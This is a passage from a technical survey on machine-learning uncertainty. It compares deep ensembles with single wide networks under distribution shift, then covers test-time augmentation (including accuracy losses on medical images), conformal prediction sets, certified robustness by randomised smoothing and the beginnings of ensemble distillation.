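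Researchers expected deep ensembles to stay better calibrated when the data change, because separately trained networks should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and disagreement lowers the averaged confidence. In most tests, ensembles do stay better calibrated than their members. Researchers still dispute whether one larger network would do equally well.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods on images, text and advertising records:

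- one network, used as it is
- one network with a temperature fitted to held-out data of the original kind
- Monte Carlo dropout
- variational inference, which learns a bell curve for every weight and averages the predictions of networks drawn from those curves
- dropout in the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer only
- a deep ensemble of ten networks

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested each method on 80 altered versions of the test photographs, made by applying 16 types of corruption (such as blur and noise) at five intensities. The table shows the median calibration error (ECE) across the corruptions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the corruptions exceeded.

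| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs and under mild corruption. On CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile calibration error was 2.2%, against 3.1% for the ensemble. Its error rose steeply as the corruption grew.

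A temperature is a fixed number, so it may not correct a network's confidence when the data change. Network A from the first section is 90% confident and right 80% of the time, and a temperature of 1.58 lowers its confidence to 80%. Suppose that blurring the photographs reduces its accuracy to 60% but its raw confidence only to 85%. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 75%, so the network is still overconfident by 15 points, compared with 25 without the temperature.

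An ensemble's confidence can fall even if no member becomes less confident. Suppose three networks each choose between two labels with 85% confidence. Their average confidence is 85% when they all choose the same label and 62% when one chooses the other. If they disagree on a tenth of ordinary photographs and half of blurred ones, the ensemble's average confidence drops from 83% on the ordinary photographs to 73% on the blurred ones.

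The ensembles were also the most accurate method on corrupted photographs. Dropout's results depended on the score. On ImageNet, it was better calibrated than the single network but had a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.733), while the ensemble scored 0.667. (These Brier scores leave out the division by the number of labels.)

The rankings varied more on other kinds of data:

- **Text.** The networks learned to sort posts from ten newsgroups, and the shifted data were posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the shifted posts. The two last-layer methods made more confident mistakes than the single network did.
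- **Advertising.** The task was to predict clicks from 37 million records, and the shift consisted of replacing categories with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook it when more than 60% of the entries were random. The ensemble's median calibration error (10.0%) was no better than the single network's (9.7%). Temperature scaling raised it to 11.3%.
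- **Handwritten digits.** Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits and by far the best on strongly rotated or displaced ones. But Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet and on text.
- **Unrelated inputs.** When the digit networks saw pictures of letters, most methods gave confident answers. In a test that mixed DNA from ten known classes of bacteria with DNA from 60 unknown ones, the ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

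Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argued in *Trust Issues* that tests on artificial corruptions don't show how methods will behave in a hospital. They trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care, left certain groups of patients out of the training data (such as those of a particular age, ethnicity or diagnosis), and checked whether the networks were less certain about the missing groups. Ensembles and nearly all the other methods failed to tell the unfamiliar patients from the familiar ones, except for newborns, who differed most from the training data.

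In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, as a data-entry error might, and most methods became more confident. A likely reason is that a huge input produces huge logits, which the softmax turns into near certainty. If every member is nearly certain of the same label, averaging their predictions doesn't lower the ensemble's confidence.

### How many members are worth having

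Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on blurred photographs. The Brier score kept improving, but five networks delivered most of the gain. The variance formula from the second section explains why. With M networks, the part of the expected Brier score that comes from their random starts shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and the rest stays the same. An ensemble of M networks therefore gets a share 1 − 1/M of the improvement that an unlimited ensemble would give:

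| Networks | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

This holds for any input, so the shares are the same on shifted data. But if the networks vary more on shifted inputs, each member helps more there.

The median Brier score over the CIFAR-10 corruptions was 0.425 for one network and 0.299 for an ensemble of ten. If these medians followed the same pattern, five networks would score about 0.313 and fifty about 0.288. Five is therefore a reasonable default under shift too, and fifty make sense only when compute is plentiful.

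### Does disagreement respond to the shift?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, agree that ensembles outperform their members. But they argue that one larger network can provide the same benefits, so an ensemble's reliability does not come from having several different predictions.

They first tested whether disagreement between members, which adds to the average member's uncertainty, responds to unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each. Their shifted data were mainly real photographs:

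- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original data sets
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but uses photographs from ImageNet

The members disagreed more on the shifted photographs, as expected. But when Abe and colleagues compared photographs on which the average member was equally uncertain, the members disagreed about as much on shifted photographs as on ordinary ones. The differences were a few per cent or not statistically significant. Some artificial corruptions were exceptions, such as severe noise for one of the designs, but they followed no consistent pattern.

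On this evidence, the members disagree more on shifted photographs because each of them is less certain there. If so, disagreement is a poor way to detect unfamiliar data, since it adds little information beyond each member's own confidence. An exact Bayesian method behaved differently when Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, whose posterior they could compute exactly, to 25 points. Its uncertainty about the right model was much higher outside the range of those points than within it, even where the noise in the data was the same.

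However, disagreement can still correct some of the members' overconfidence, whether or not it singles out shifted inputs.

### Effective robustness

Abe and colleagues next asked whether ensembles lose less accuracy under shift than single networks do. In 2020, Taori and colleagues had plotted many networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs against their accuracy on shifted ones, and found that the points often lie close to a line. A network is effectively robust if its accuracy on shifted data is higher than the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy.

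For example, suppose that networks with 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs get 80% on shifted ones, and networks with 94% get 86%. The line through these points predicts 83% for an ensemble with 92% accuracy on ordinary photographs. If the ensemble gets 83%, its ordinary accuracy fully accounts for the result, but if it gets 85%, it has two points of effective robustness.

Abe and colleagues used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design, along with networks they had trained themselves. They built some ensembles from four networks of the same design and others from four different networks of similar accuracy. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. The same was true for NLL and the Brier score, although the NLL trend was less straight. Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and multi-input multi-output networks weren't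 effectively robust either.

The evidence is weakest for calibration, which is where Ovadia and colleagues had found the largest advantage for ensembles. A single network's ECE on ordinary photographs hardly predicts its ECE on shifted ones, so there is no line to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues therefore switched to a variant that squares the gap in each bin. This gave a clear trend on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the fitted line explained only about 11% of the variation. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles did show some effective robustness by ordinary ECE. (The published trend statistics for CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying mistake.)

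### Four small networks or one wide one

The most direct comparison was between four 18-layer networks (ResNet-18) and one wider network of the same depth. A second comparison used an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design:

| Accuracy | Ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10) | Shifted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 94.26% | 86.10% (CIFAR-10.1) |
| One wide network | 94.28% | 86.26% (CIFAR-10.1) |
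| VGG-11 ensemble | 93.44% | 67.88% (CINIC-10) |
| One wide network | 94.32% | 68.84% (CINIC-10) |

The ensemble of four ResNet-18s and the wide network also had about the same Brier score, 0.084 on ordinary photographs and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. Abe and colleagues found that the two tended to outperform a single ResNet-18 by similar amounts on the same photographs. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on ordinary photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones.

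Some of that correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same starting network, and a photograph it got badly wrong leaves room for both the ensemble and the wide network to improve. To account for this, Abe and colleagues also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with similar performance. The ensemble and the wide network were about as similar to each other as the members of those pairs were.

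*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this result for random-feature models. These are simplified networks whose hidden units are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last layer. If each member has more hidden units than there are training examples and fits those examples exactly, the average of infinitely many members makes the same predictions as one network with infinitely many units.

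The two options are also close with a limited budget. The variance of one model's prediction around that limit is roughly inversely proportional to its number of units, so a model with M times as many units has about 1/M of the variance. Averaging M separate models also divides the variance by M. The proof shows that disagreement measures how far a member's prediction typically is from that of a model with unlimited units. Disagreement matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the hidden units.

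The equivalence fails when the members are too small to fit their training data, as is usual for the weaker learners in classic ensembles. Dern and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 records of Californian house prices, and an ensemble had about the same error as a single larger network with the same total number of weights.

An ensemble of language models can do better than one larger model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on a limited amount of text and estimated the lowest loss they could reach. The estimate was 3.43 for a single model, however large, and 3.34 for a growing ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each. Three such models were enough to beat the single model's limit. Choosing the training settings to suit large ensembles lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27.

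The paper's explanation, taken from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that when several features would each be enough to classify most examples, one network tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. This can't happen in random-feature models because their hidden units don't learn. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage holds under distribution shift.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

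To test whether ensembles do better only because they contain more weights, Ovadia and colleagues retrained their single network and their dropout network for CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters, the pattern detectors in each layer. Under medium and high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals. Abe and colleagues later found that a wider network could match an ensemble. Several differences between the studies may explain the conflicting results.

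Abe and colleagues chose a single network that performed about as well as the ensemble, whereas Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in theirs. Doubling the filters multiplies the weights by only about four, because a layer's weights connect every incoming filter to every outgoing one, while an ensemble of ten has ten times the weights. The control used by Ovadia and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out that a much larger network would have matched the ensemble.

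In the other study, the single network that matched the ensemble may have been very large. Dern and colleagues describe Abe's wide network as having four times the width. If that means four times the filters of a ResNet-18, the network has about sixteen times as many weights as one ResNet-18, or four times as many as the whole ensemble.

The kind of shift probably matters. Most of Abe and colleagues' evidence comes from newly collected photographs, while Ovadia and colleagues used artificial corruptions, some of them severe. If networks always stayed on the line, any gain in ordinary accuracy from doubling the filters would also have brought a gain under shift. Abe and colleagues report that single networks can leave the line under the strongest corruptions, although the ensembles still overlapped with them there.

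Ovadia and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 ensembles from 20-layer networks much narrower than a ResNet-18. Dern and colleagues' equivalence requires members large enough to fit their training data perfectly. Averaging smaller members might therefore provide a benefit that a single wider network doesn't, but neither study tested this.

Calibration error was the first study's main evidence for ensembles, but the second study provides less information about it than about any other score.

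The two findings are compatible if stated narrowly. An ensemble is more reliable under shift than one of its members, and a single network that matches the ensemble on ordinary data will usually come close to it on mildly shifted data too. Abe and colleagues concede that training such a network isn't always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembling, which requires no redesign, as a dependable way to improve a network.

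An ensemble can also be made of larger networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* examined more than 1,000 ensembles and found that using larger members improved an ensemble far more than combining members with different designs or training procedures, even though larger members often disagreed less with each other.

### Real shifts and pretrained networks

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested eight tasks under real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain, and photographs from new locations. They trained 420 networks and built each ensemble from three drawn at random. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members with every calibration method tested.

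Their results also qualify the earlier advice to calibrate an ensemble after averaging. Fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble gave better calibration on ordinary data, but fitting one to each member before averaging was better on shifted data. A plausible reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes in the members.

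For single networks, the best remedy was to add unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary examples. This lowered the calibration error under shift on every task, but sometimes raised it on ordinary data. For ensembles, it often made calibration worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared ensembles only with their own members, so their study doesn't settle whether a larger network would do as well, though it offers a clue. Networks that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images) were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Based on a separate test, they attributed this to the pretraining rather than the networks' size. Ensembles of these fine-tuned networks were the best calibrated.

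Outside image classification, the gains from ensembling vary. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, predicted temperatures with gradient-boosted trees on a data set built to include real shifts. They measured calibration as the gap between the typical error and the predicted standard deviation, divided by the predicted standard deviation. This was 3.55 for one boosted model and 1.08 for an ensemble of ten, which is much better but still far from the ideal of zero. On house prices, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* found that the deep ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood under shift, while the single network had the best calibration.

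The gains were smallest for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembles of five networks raised the probability on the correct label by less than 1%, compared with roughly 20% on standard image benchmarks. The gains were no larger when the data changed, and ensembles of ten gave nearly identical results.

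*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that practitioners now usually download a large pretrained network and fine-tune it, and that training or running several such networks can take too much compute. An option that takes less compute is to keep one pretrained network frozen and train several small classifiers, called probes, on its outputs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested calibration with networks pretrained on satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, one network's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of probes helped but left a large error. A single probe based on a Gaussian process did better, roughly halving the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The probes in an ensemble all receive the same outputs from the frozen network, so they are likely to make the same mistakes when cloud distorts those outputs.

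## When does test-time augmentation help, and when does it harm?

The ensembles so far get varied predictions for one input by changing the model. Test-time augmentation keeps a single trained network and changes the input instead:

1. Choose M alterations, such as mirroring or cropping a photograph.
2. Apply each one to the input x. The altered copies a₁(x) … a_M(x) are called views.
3. Run the network f on every view.
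4. Average the probabilities:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ f(aₘ(x))

The network needs no retraining, so engineers can add the method to a finished system. Each view costs another run of the network.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used test-time augmentation for their ImageNet networks in 2012. They cropped five patches from each photograph, mirrored each patch, and averaged the network's probabilities over the ten resulting patches. Later ImageNet entrants used similar sets of crops and flips, often with several zoom levels.

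Two conditions have to hold. The alteration must not change the correct label: a mirrored fox is still a fox, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". The network must also handle altered inputs well, and a network that has seen only upright foxes may mislabel an upside-down one. (With language models, the counterpart is paraphrasing the prompt.)

### Better than the average view, not the original image

Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proves that the squared error of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average squared error of the individual views. This is Krogh and Vedelsby's result with views in place of ensemble members, and it has the same gap. Averaging can still do worse than running the network once on the unaltered image, because that prediction may have a much lower error than the average view.

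Suppose a network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph of a fox, and 0.5 and 0.4 on two altered copies. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.36, which average 0.21. Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. This is lower than the average error, as the theorem guarantees, but sixteen times the error on the original.

With one original and one altered view, the exact condition for a gain is simple. Let a be the average squared error on originals, b the average squared error on altered copies, and c the average product of the two errors. The equal average has an error of (a + b + 2c)/4, which is below a only if

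b + 2c < 3a

If the network does as well on the altered copies as on the originals (b = a), averaging helps unless the errors are identical. If the altered copies are harder, averaging can hurt. For example, with a = 0.04, b = 0.09 and c = 0.03, it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.0475.

Unequal weights can fix this. Kimura derives the best weights for any number of views from the matrix of these error products. Here they are 6/7 for the original and 1/7 for the copy, which lowers the error to 0.0386. The formula inverts the matrix, which is unreliable when the views' errors are nearly the same. Kimura expects the errors to usually be this similar, because all the views go through one network.

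### Thirty views of each photograph

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, tested two sets of views. The standard set had 30 views, which combined two flips, five crops and three zoom levels (none, 4% and 10%). The expanded set had 128 views, some with changes of colour or contrast. They tested four network designs on ImageNet and on Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. All the ImageNet networks had been trained on flipped and cropped photographs.

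The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one run on the original photograph. The "learned" columns use weights fitted to labelled data, as explained below.

| | 30 views, plain average | 30 views, learned | 128 views, plain average | 128 views, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
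| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, small network | +1.3 | +1.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

The plain average of 30 views raised accuracy in all ten combinations of network and data set. The average of 128 views raised it in nine, though some of the gains were tiny. The larger set took four times as much compute and usually improved accuracy less, probably because it included alterations that were not used in training.

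Despite these net gains, averaging also makes many correct predictions wrong. When ResNet-18 averaged its predictions over 30 views of each ImageNet photograph, a little over a third of the labels that changed became wrong. If that share counts only changes between right and wrong labels, the net gain of 1.65 points means that averaging corrected the labels of about 3.6 photographs in every hundred and made about 1.9 wrong.

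Crops caused much of the damage on ImageNet, because they favour small or off-centre objects:

- **One object inside another.** A photograph labelled "palace" became "dome", because some crops show mostly the dome.
- **Several objects in one picture.** A photograph may contain both a piano and a trombone but carry only one of the labels.
- **Similar categories.** Size helps to tell a leatherback turtle from a terrapin, and zooming in hides it. A close-up of an Egyptian cat shows mainly fur, and the network labelled it "tabby".

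ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so some of these "errors" are arguably valid answers. The flower labels don't overlap, and the effect of test-time augmentation on those photographs depended on the species. It helped most with roses, since any crop of a rose still shows the texture of its petals, and did the most harm with bougainvilleas, since a crop can miss the white stamen that distinguishes them.

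### Learning the weights

If some views mislead the network, they should count for less. Shanmugam and colleagues fit a weight θₘ for each view and apply it to the logits zₘₖ that the network gives label k on that view:

combined logit for label k = Σₘ θₘ zₘₖ

A softmax then turns the combined logits into probabilities. A more flexible version learns a separate weight θₘₖ for every pair of view and label, so crops can count for roses but not for bougainvilleas. In both versions the weights can't be negative, and gradient descent chooses them to minimise the NLL on labelled images that the network did not train on.

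With 30 views, the flexible version needs 3,060 weights for the 102 flower categories but 30,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where the researchers had only about 25 labelled photographs per category. So on held-out images, the flexible version did better for the flowers and the simpler version did better for ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the learned weight for the 10% zoom was zero for every network design, which fits the diagnosis that zooming in misleads the networks. But with 30 views, the learned weights did slightly worse than a plain average for two of the four ImageNet networks. They helped more on the flower images and with the expanded set of views, which had more bad views to discard. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of the 128 views got a weight above zero, so the other 91 need not be run.

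A small network with weighted views can also beat a large one without them. On the flower photographs, MobileNetV2 (about 3.4 million parameters) reached 92.6%, compared with 91.7% for ResNet-50 (about 23 million). The small network uses less memory but has to run up to 30 times per photograph.

### Medical images that lost accuracy

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports a much worse outcome. Medeiros trained four kinds of model on three sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, then compared a single prediction on the original image with the average prediction over 50 altered copies. The copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, colour changes and blur.

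| Accuracy, original → 50 views | Colon tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pixels | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Plain neural network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, by up to 31.6 points. Three of those losses were 0.6 points or less and could easily be due to chance, but the losses on tissue and blood cells are far too large for that.

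In Medeiros's curves, accuracy for most models drops sharply when one altered copy replaces the original, then partly recovers as more copies are averaged. This contradicts his claim that the harm grows steadily with the number of copies. ResNet-18 lost up to 43 points on tissue with one copy and 31.6 with 50. Averaging could not undo all the harm because much of the error was common to all the altered copies.

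He attributes the damage mainly to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages stored during training. Altered images shift those signals, so the stored averages no longer fit. This explains only part of the loss, because logistic regression and the plain network have no such layers and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. At ten views, recomputing the stored averages from altered images reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 9.2 points with altered copies alone to 1.3, but it worsened the results on tissue.

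A simpler explanation is that the models had never learned to handle altered images, since Medeiros describes the training images as unaltered. A slide of colon tissue has no right way up, so flipping or rotating it doesn't change the label, and the fault must lie in how the models respond. The images were also only 28 by 28 pixels, small enough for a slight rotation or blur to destroy fine detail. We can't separate these causes from this study, because it didn't test the same models trained on altered images or run at a higher resolution.

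The 50 views also did not include the original image. When Medeiros used it alongside a single altered copy, the small network's loss on tissue shrank from 37.0 points to 8.6. With ten or more copies, the original had too little weight in the average to help much.

This small study has one author, used about an hour of computing and reports no margins of error. It still shows that a default set of alterations can ruin a good classifier, and that a quick test on labelled images would reveal the problem.

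### Views as a measure of confidence

Training without altered images doesn't always lead to harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, worked on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scan, for instance as brain or background. If someone rotates the scan, the correct answer rotates with it, so the predictions have to be turned back before they can vote. With T for a random rotation, flip and rescaling, T⁻¹ for its reverse, and e for a little random noise, the prediction from run n is

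yₙ = Tₙ( f( Tₙ⁻¹(X − eₙ) ) )

Each pixel then gets the label that most runs gave it. The table shows the Dice score, which measures how much the predicted region overlaps the one experts drew. A perfect match scores 100%.

| | One run | Monte Carlo dropout | Altered views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain, trained without altered scans | 90.3% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Fetal brain, trained with them | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
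| Brain tumour, trained without altered scans | 87.3% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Brain tumour, trained with them | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.4% |

These rows are for U-Net, and the other network designs behaved similarly. The views helped in every row, including those where the network had trained only on unaltered scans. The brain lies at many angles in the fetal scans, which may have taught the network about rotation. But the tumour scans were aligned with one another, so that can't be the whole reason. The larger images probably helped too, since rotating them loses less detail.

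Wang and colleagues also used disagreement between views to flag doubtful pixels. If 15 of 20 runs label a pixel "brain" and five label it "background", the entropy of the votes is 0.56 nats. The views produced fewer confident errors than dropout, which was often confident about regions the network had mislabelled.

They call this uncertainty aleatoric, but the spread also depends on how sensitive the network is to the alterations. A network that gives the same answer at every angle would show no spread, however poorly it identified tumours.

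**Calibration.** Averaging predictions over augmented views lowers confidence, as averaging networks does. In Medeiros's tests, it helped a poorly calibrated network and harmed a well-calibrated one. On skin lesions, it cut ResNet-18's calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. On blood cells, it raised the small network's error from 0.011 to 0.136.

Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, use the augmented views only to adjust confidence. They choose weights that always preserve the label predicted from the original image, so accuracy can't fall. In most of their tests, they report better calibration than the leading methods for adjusting a trained network's probabilities.

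**Prediction sets.** Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A basic version works as follows:

1. Rank the labels for each image by probability. Give each label a score equal to its own probability plus that of every label ranked above it.
2. On labelled calibration images, find the threshold that about 95% of the correct labels' scores fall below.
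3. For a new image, return every label whose score is below the threshold.

If the network gives fox 0.50, wolf 0.30, dog 0.15 and cat 0.05, the scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. A threshold of 0.9 gives the set {fox, wolf}. The guarantee holds for any network, as long as the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A poor network produces large sets, which are of little use.

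Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, fitted the weight given to each altered view of an image on a fifth of the labelled images and the threshold on the rest, since using the same images for both could break the guarantee. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a 99% guarantee, learned weights over 12 alterations shrank the average prediction set from 37.8 labels to 31.2. A plain average over the same alterations gave 35.6, while a plain average over two gentle ones, a crop and a flip, did about as well as the learned weights, at 31.7.

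Test-time augmentation made conformal prediction sets 10% smaller on average across the tests, and 14% smaller on artificially corrupted photographs. The sets still contained the correct label as often as before, although conformal prediction offers no guarantee on shifted data. The benefit was unclear on a dataset of bird photographs with far fewer labelled images.

Averaging predictions over augmented views corrected the top label for only 3% of the images whose prediction sets shrank. More often, it moved the correct label up from a low rank, for example from 200th to 100th. This doesn't change accuracy, but it lets a smaller set include the correct label.

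The learned weights don't seem to carry over from one setup to another. Blur had a weight of zero in the 2025 experiments and a high weight in the earlier ones, although both used ImageNet.

### Randomised smoothing

All the gains so far come from experiments. For one kind of alteration, random noise, a vote over altered copies has a mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee concerns adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes that an attacker makes to an image so that a network outputs the wrong label. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. The noise is usually much larger than the attacker's change and masks it.

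Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the winning label on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than R can alter the result of the vote, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A change of size 1.0 could be one pixel going from black to white, or 1,000 pixels each moving by about 3% of that range.

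With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, R is 0.64 when 90% of noisy copies get the winning label and 1.16 when 99% do.

The proof for two labels considers the worst classifier that fits the known p_A. That classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, so moving the image by a distance d lowers the winning label's probability as much as possible, to

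Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

The vote stays the same as long as this is above one half, which is true when d is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no method can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If that bound is one half or less, the method abstains. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds.

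The sample size also limits the radius R. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), which limits R to about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 1.5σ with 100. Predicting without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and the method abstained on 12% of photographs.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise:

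| Radius to certify | Noise σ | Correct and certified at that radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues also list 19% for a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.50. The radius at that noise level is capped at about 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.00. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet photographs right, so even the mildest setting lowers accuracy by nine points.

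Test-time augmentation's second condition applies here too. A network trained only on clean photographs may fail on noisy ones, which makes p_A low and the certificate small or missing. Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise of the same strength to the training images.

The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same for changes within distance R, and the label may still be wrong. Rotating or shifting a detailed photograph usually changes the pixels by far more than R. An attacker may also be able to make the method abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* describes later work (2022) that certifies regions of other shapes, and also notes a series of negative results about the method.

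## Can an ensemble be distilled into one network, and what is lost?

Deep ensembles, repeated dropout passes and test-time augmentation all multiply the computation needed for each prediction. Distillation moves the extra computation into training. A single network, called the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble, called the teacher, on a set of inputs. Only the student is then needed to make predictions.

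Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, sampled artificial inputs that resembled their training data, labelled them with an ensemble, and trained a neural network on them. In *Model Compression* (2006), Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil applied the idea to ensembles of thousands of simple models. They labelled unlabelled data with the ensemble and trained a small neural network, the student, only on those labels. The students had about a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often just as accurate. FastML's *Geoff Hinton's dark knowledge* quotes Caruana's claim that compression can make models "1000 times smaller and faster". The factor depends on how much larger the ensemble is than it needs to be. For an ensemble of ten neural networks, a student the size of one member is ten times smaller.

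### Softened targets

The teacher's probabilities indicate which mistakes would be reasonable, unlike a training label such as "fox". In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a model that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". Such small probabilities barely affect the training loss, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of the softmax for both teacher and student. If the teacher's logits for three labels are 5, 3 and 0, its probabilities are 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006 at a temperature of 1, and 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15 at a temperature of 4. The order is the same, but the second and third labels now have more effect on the loss.

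With pₖ(T) for the teacher's probability of label k at temperature T, qₖ(T) for the student's, and y for the correct label, the loss on one example is

loss = α · [−ln q_y(1)] + (1 − α) · T² · [−Σₖ pₖ(T) ln qₖ(T)]

The first term is the NLL on the correct label. The second is lowest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term's gradients shrink roughly as 1/T², so multiplying it by T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a small weight on the first term. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

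At very high temperatures, the second term amounts to the squared difference between the two networks' logits, which Caruana's group had already used as a training objective. At lower temperatures, very negative logits, which may be mostly noise, have less influence on training. In tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

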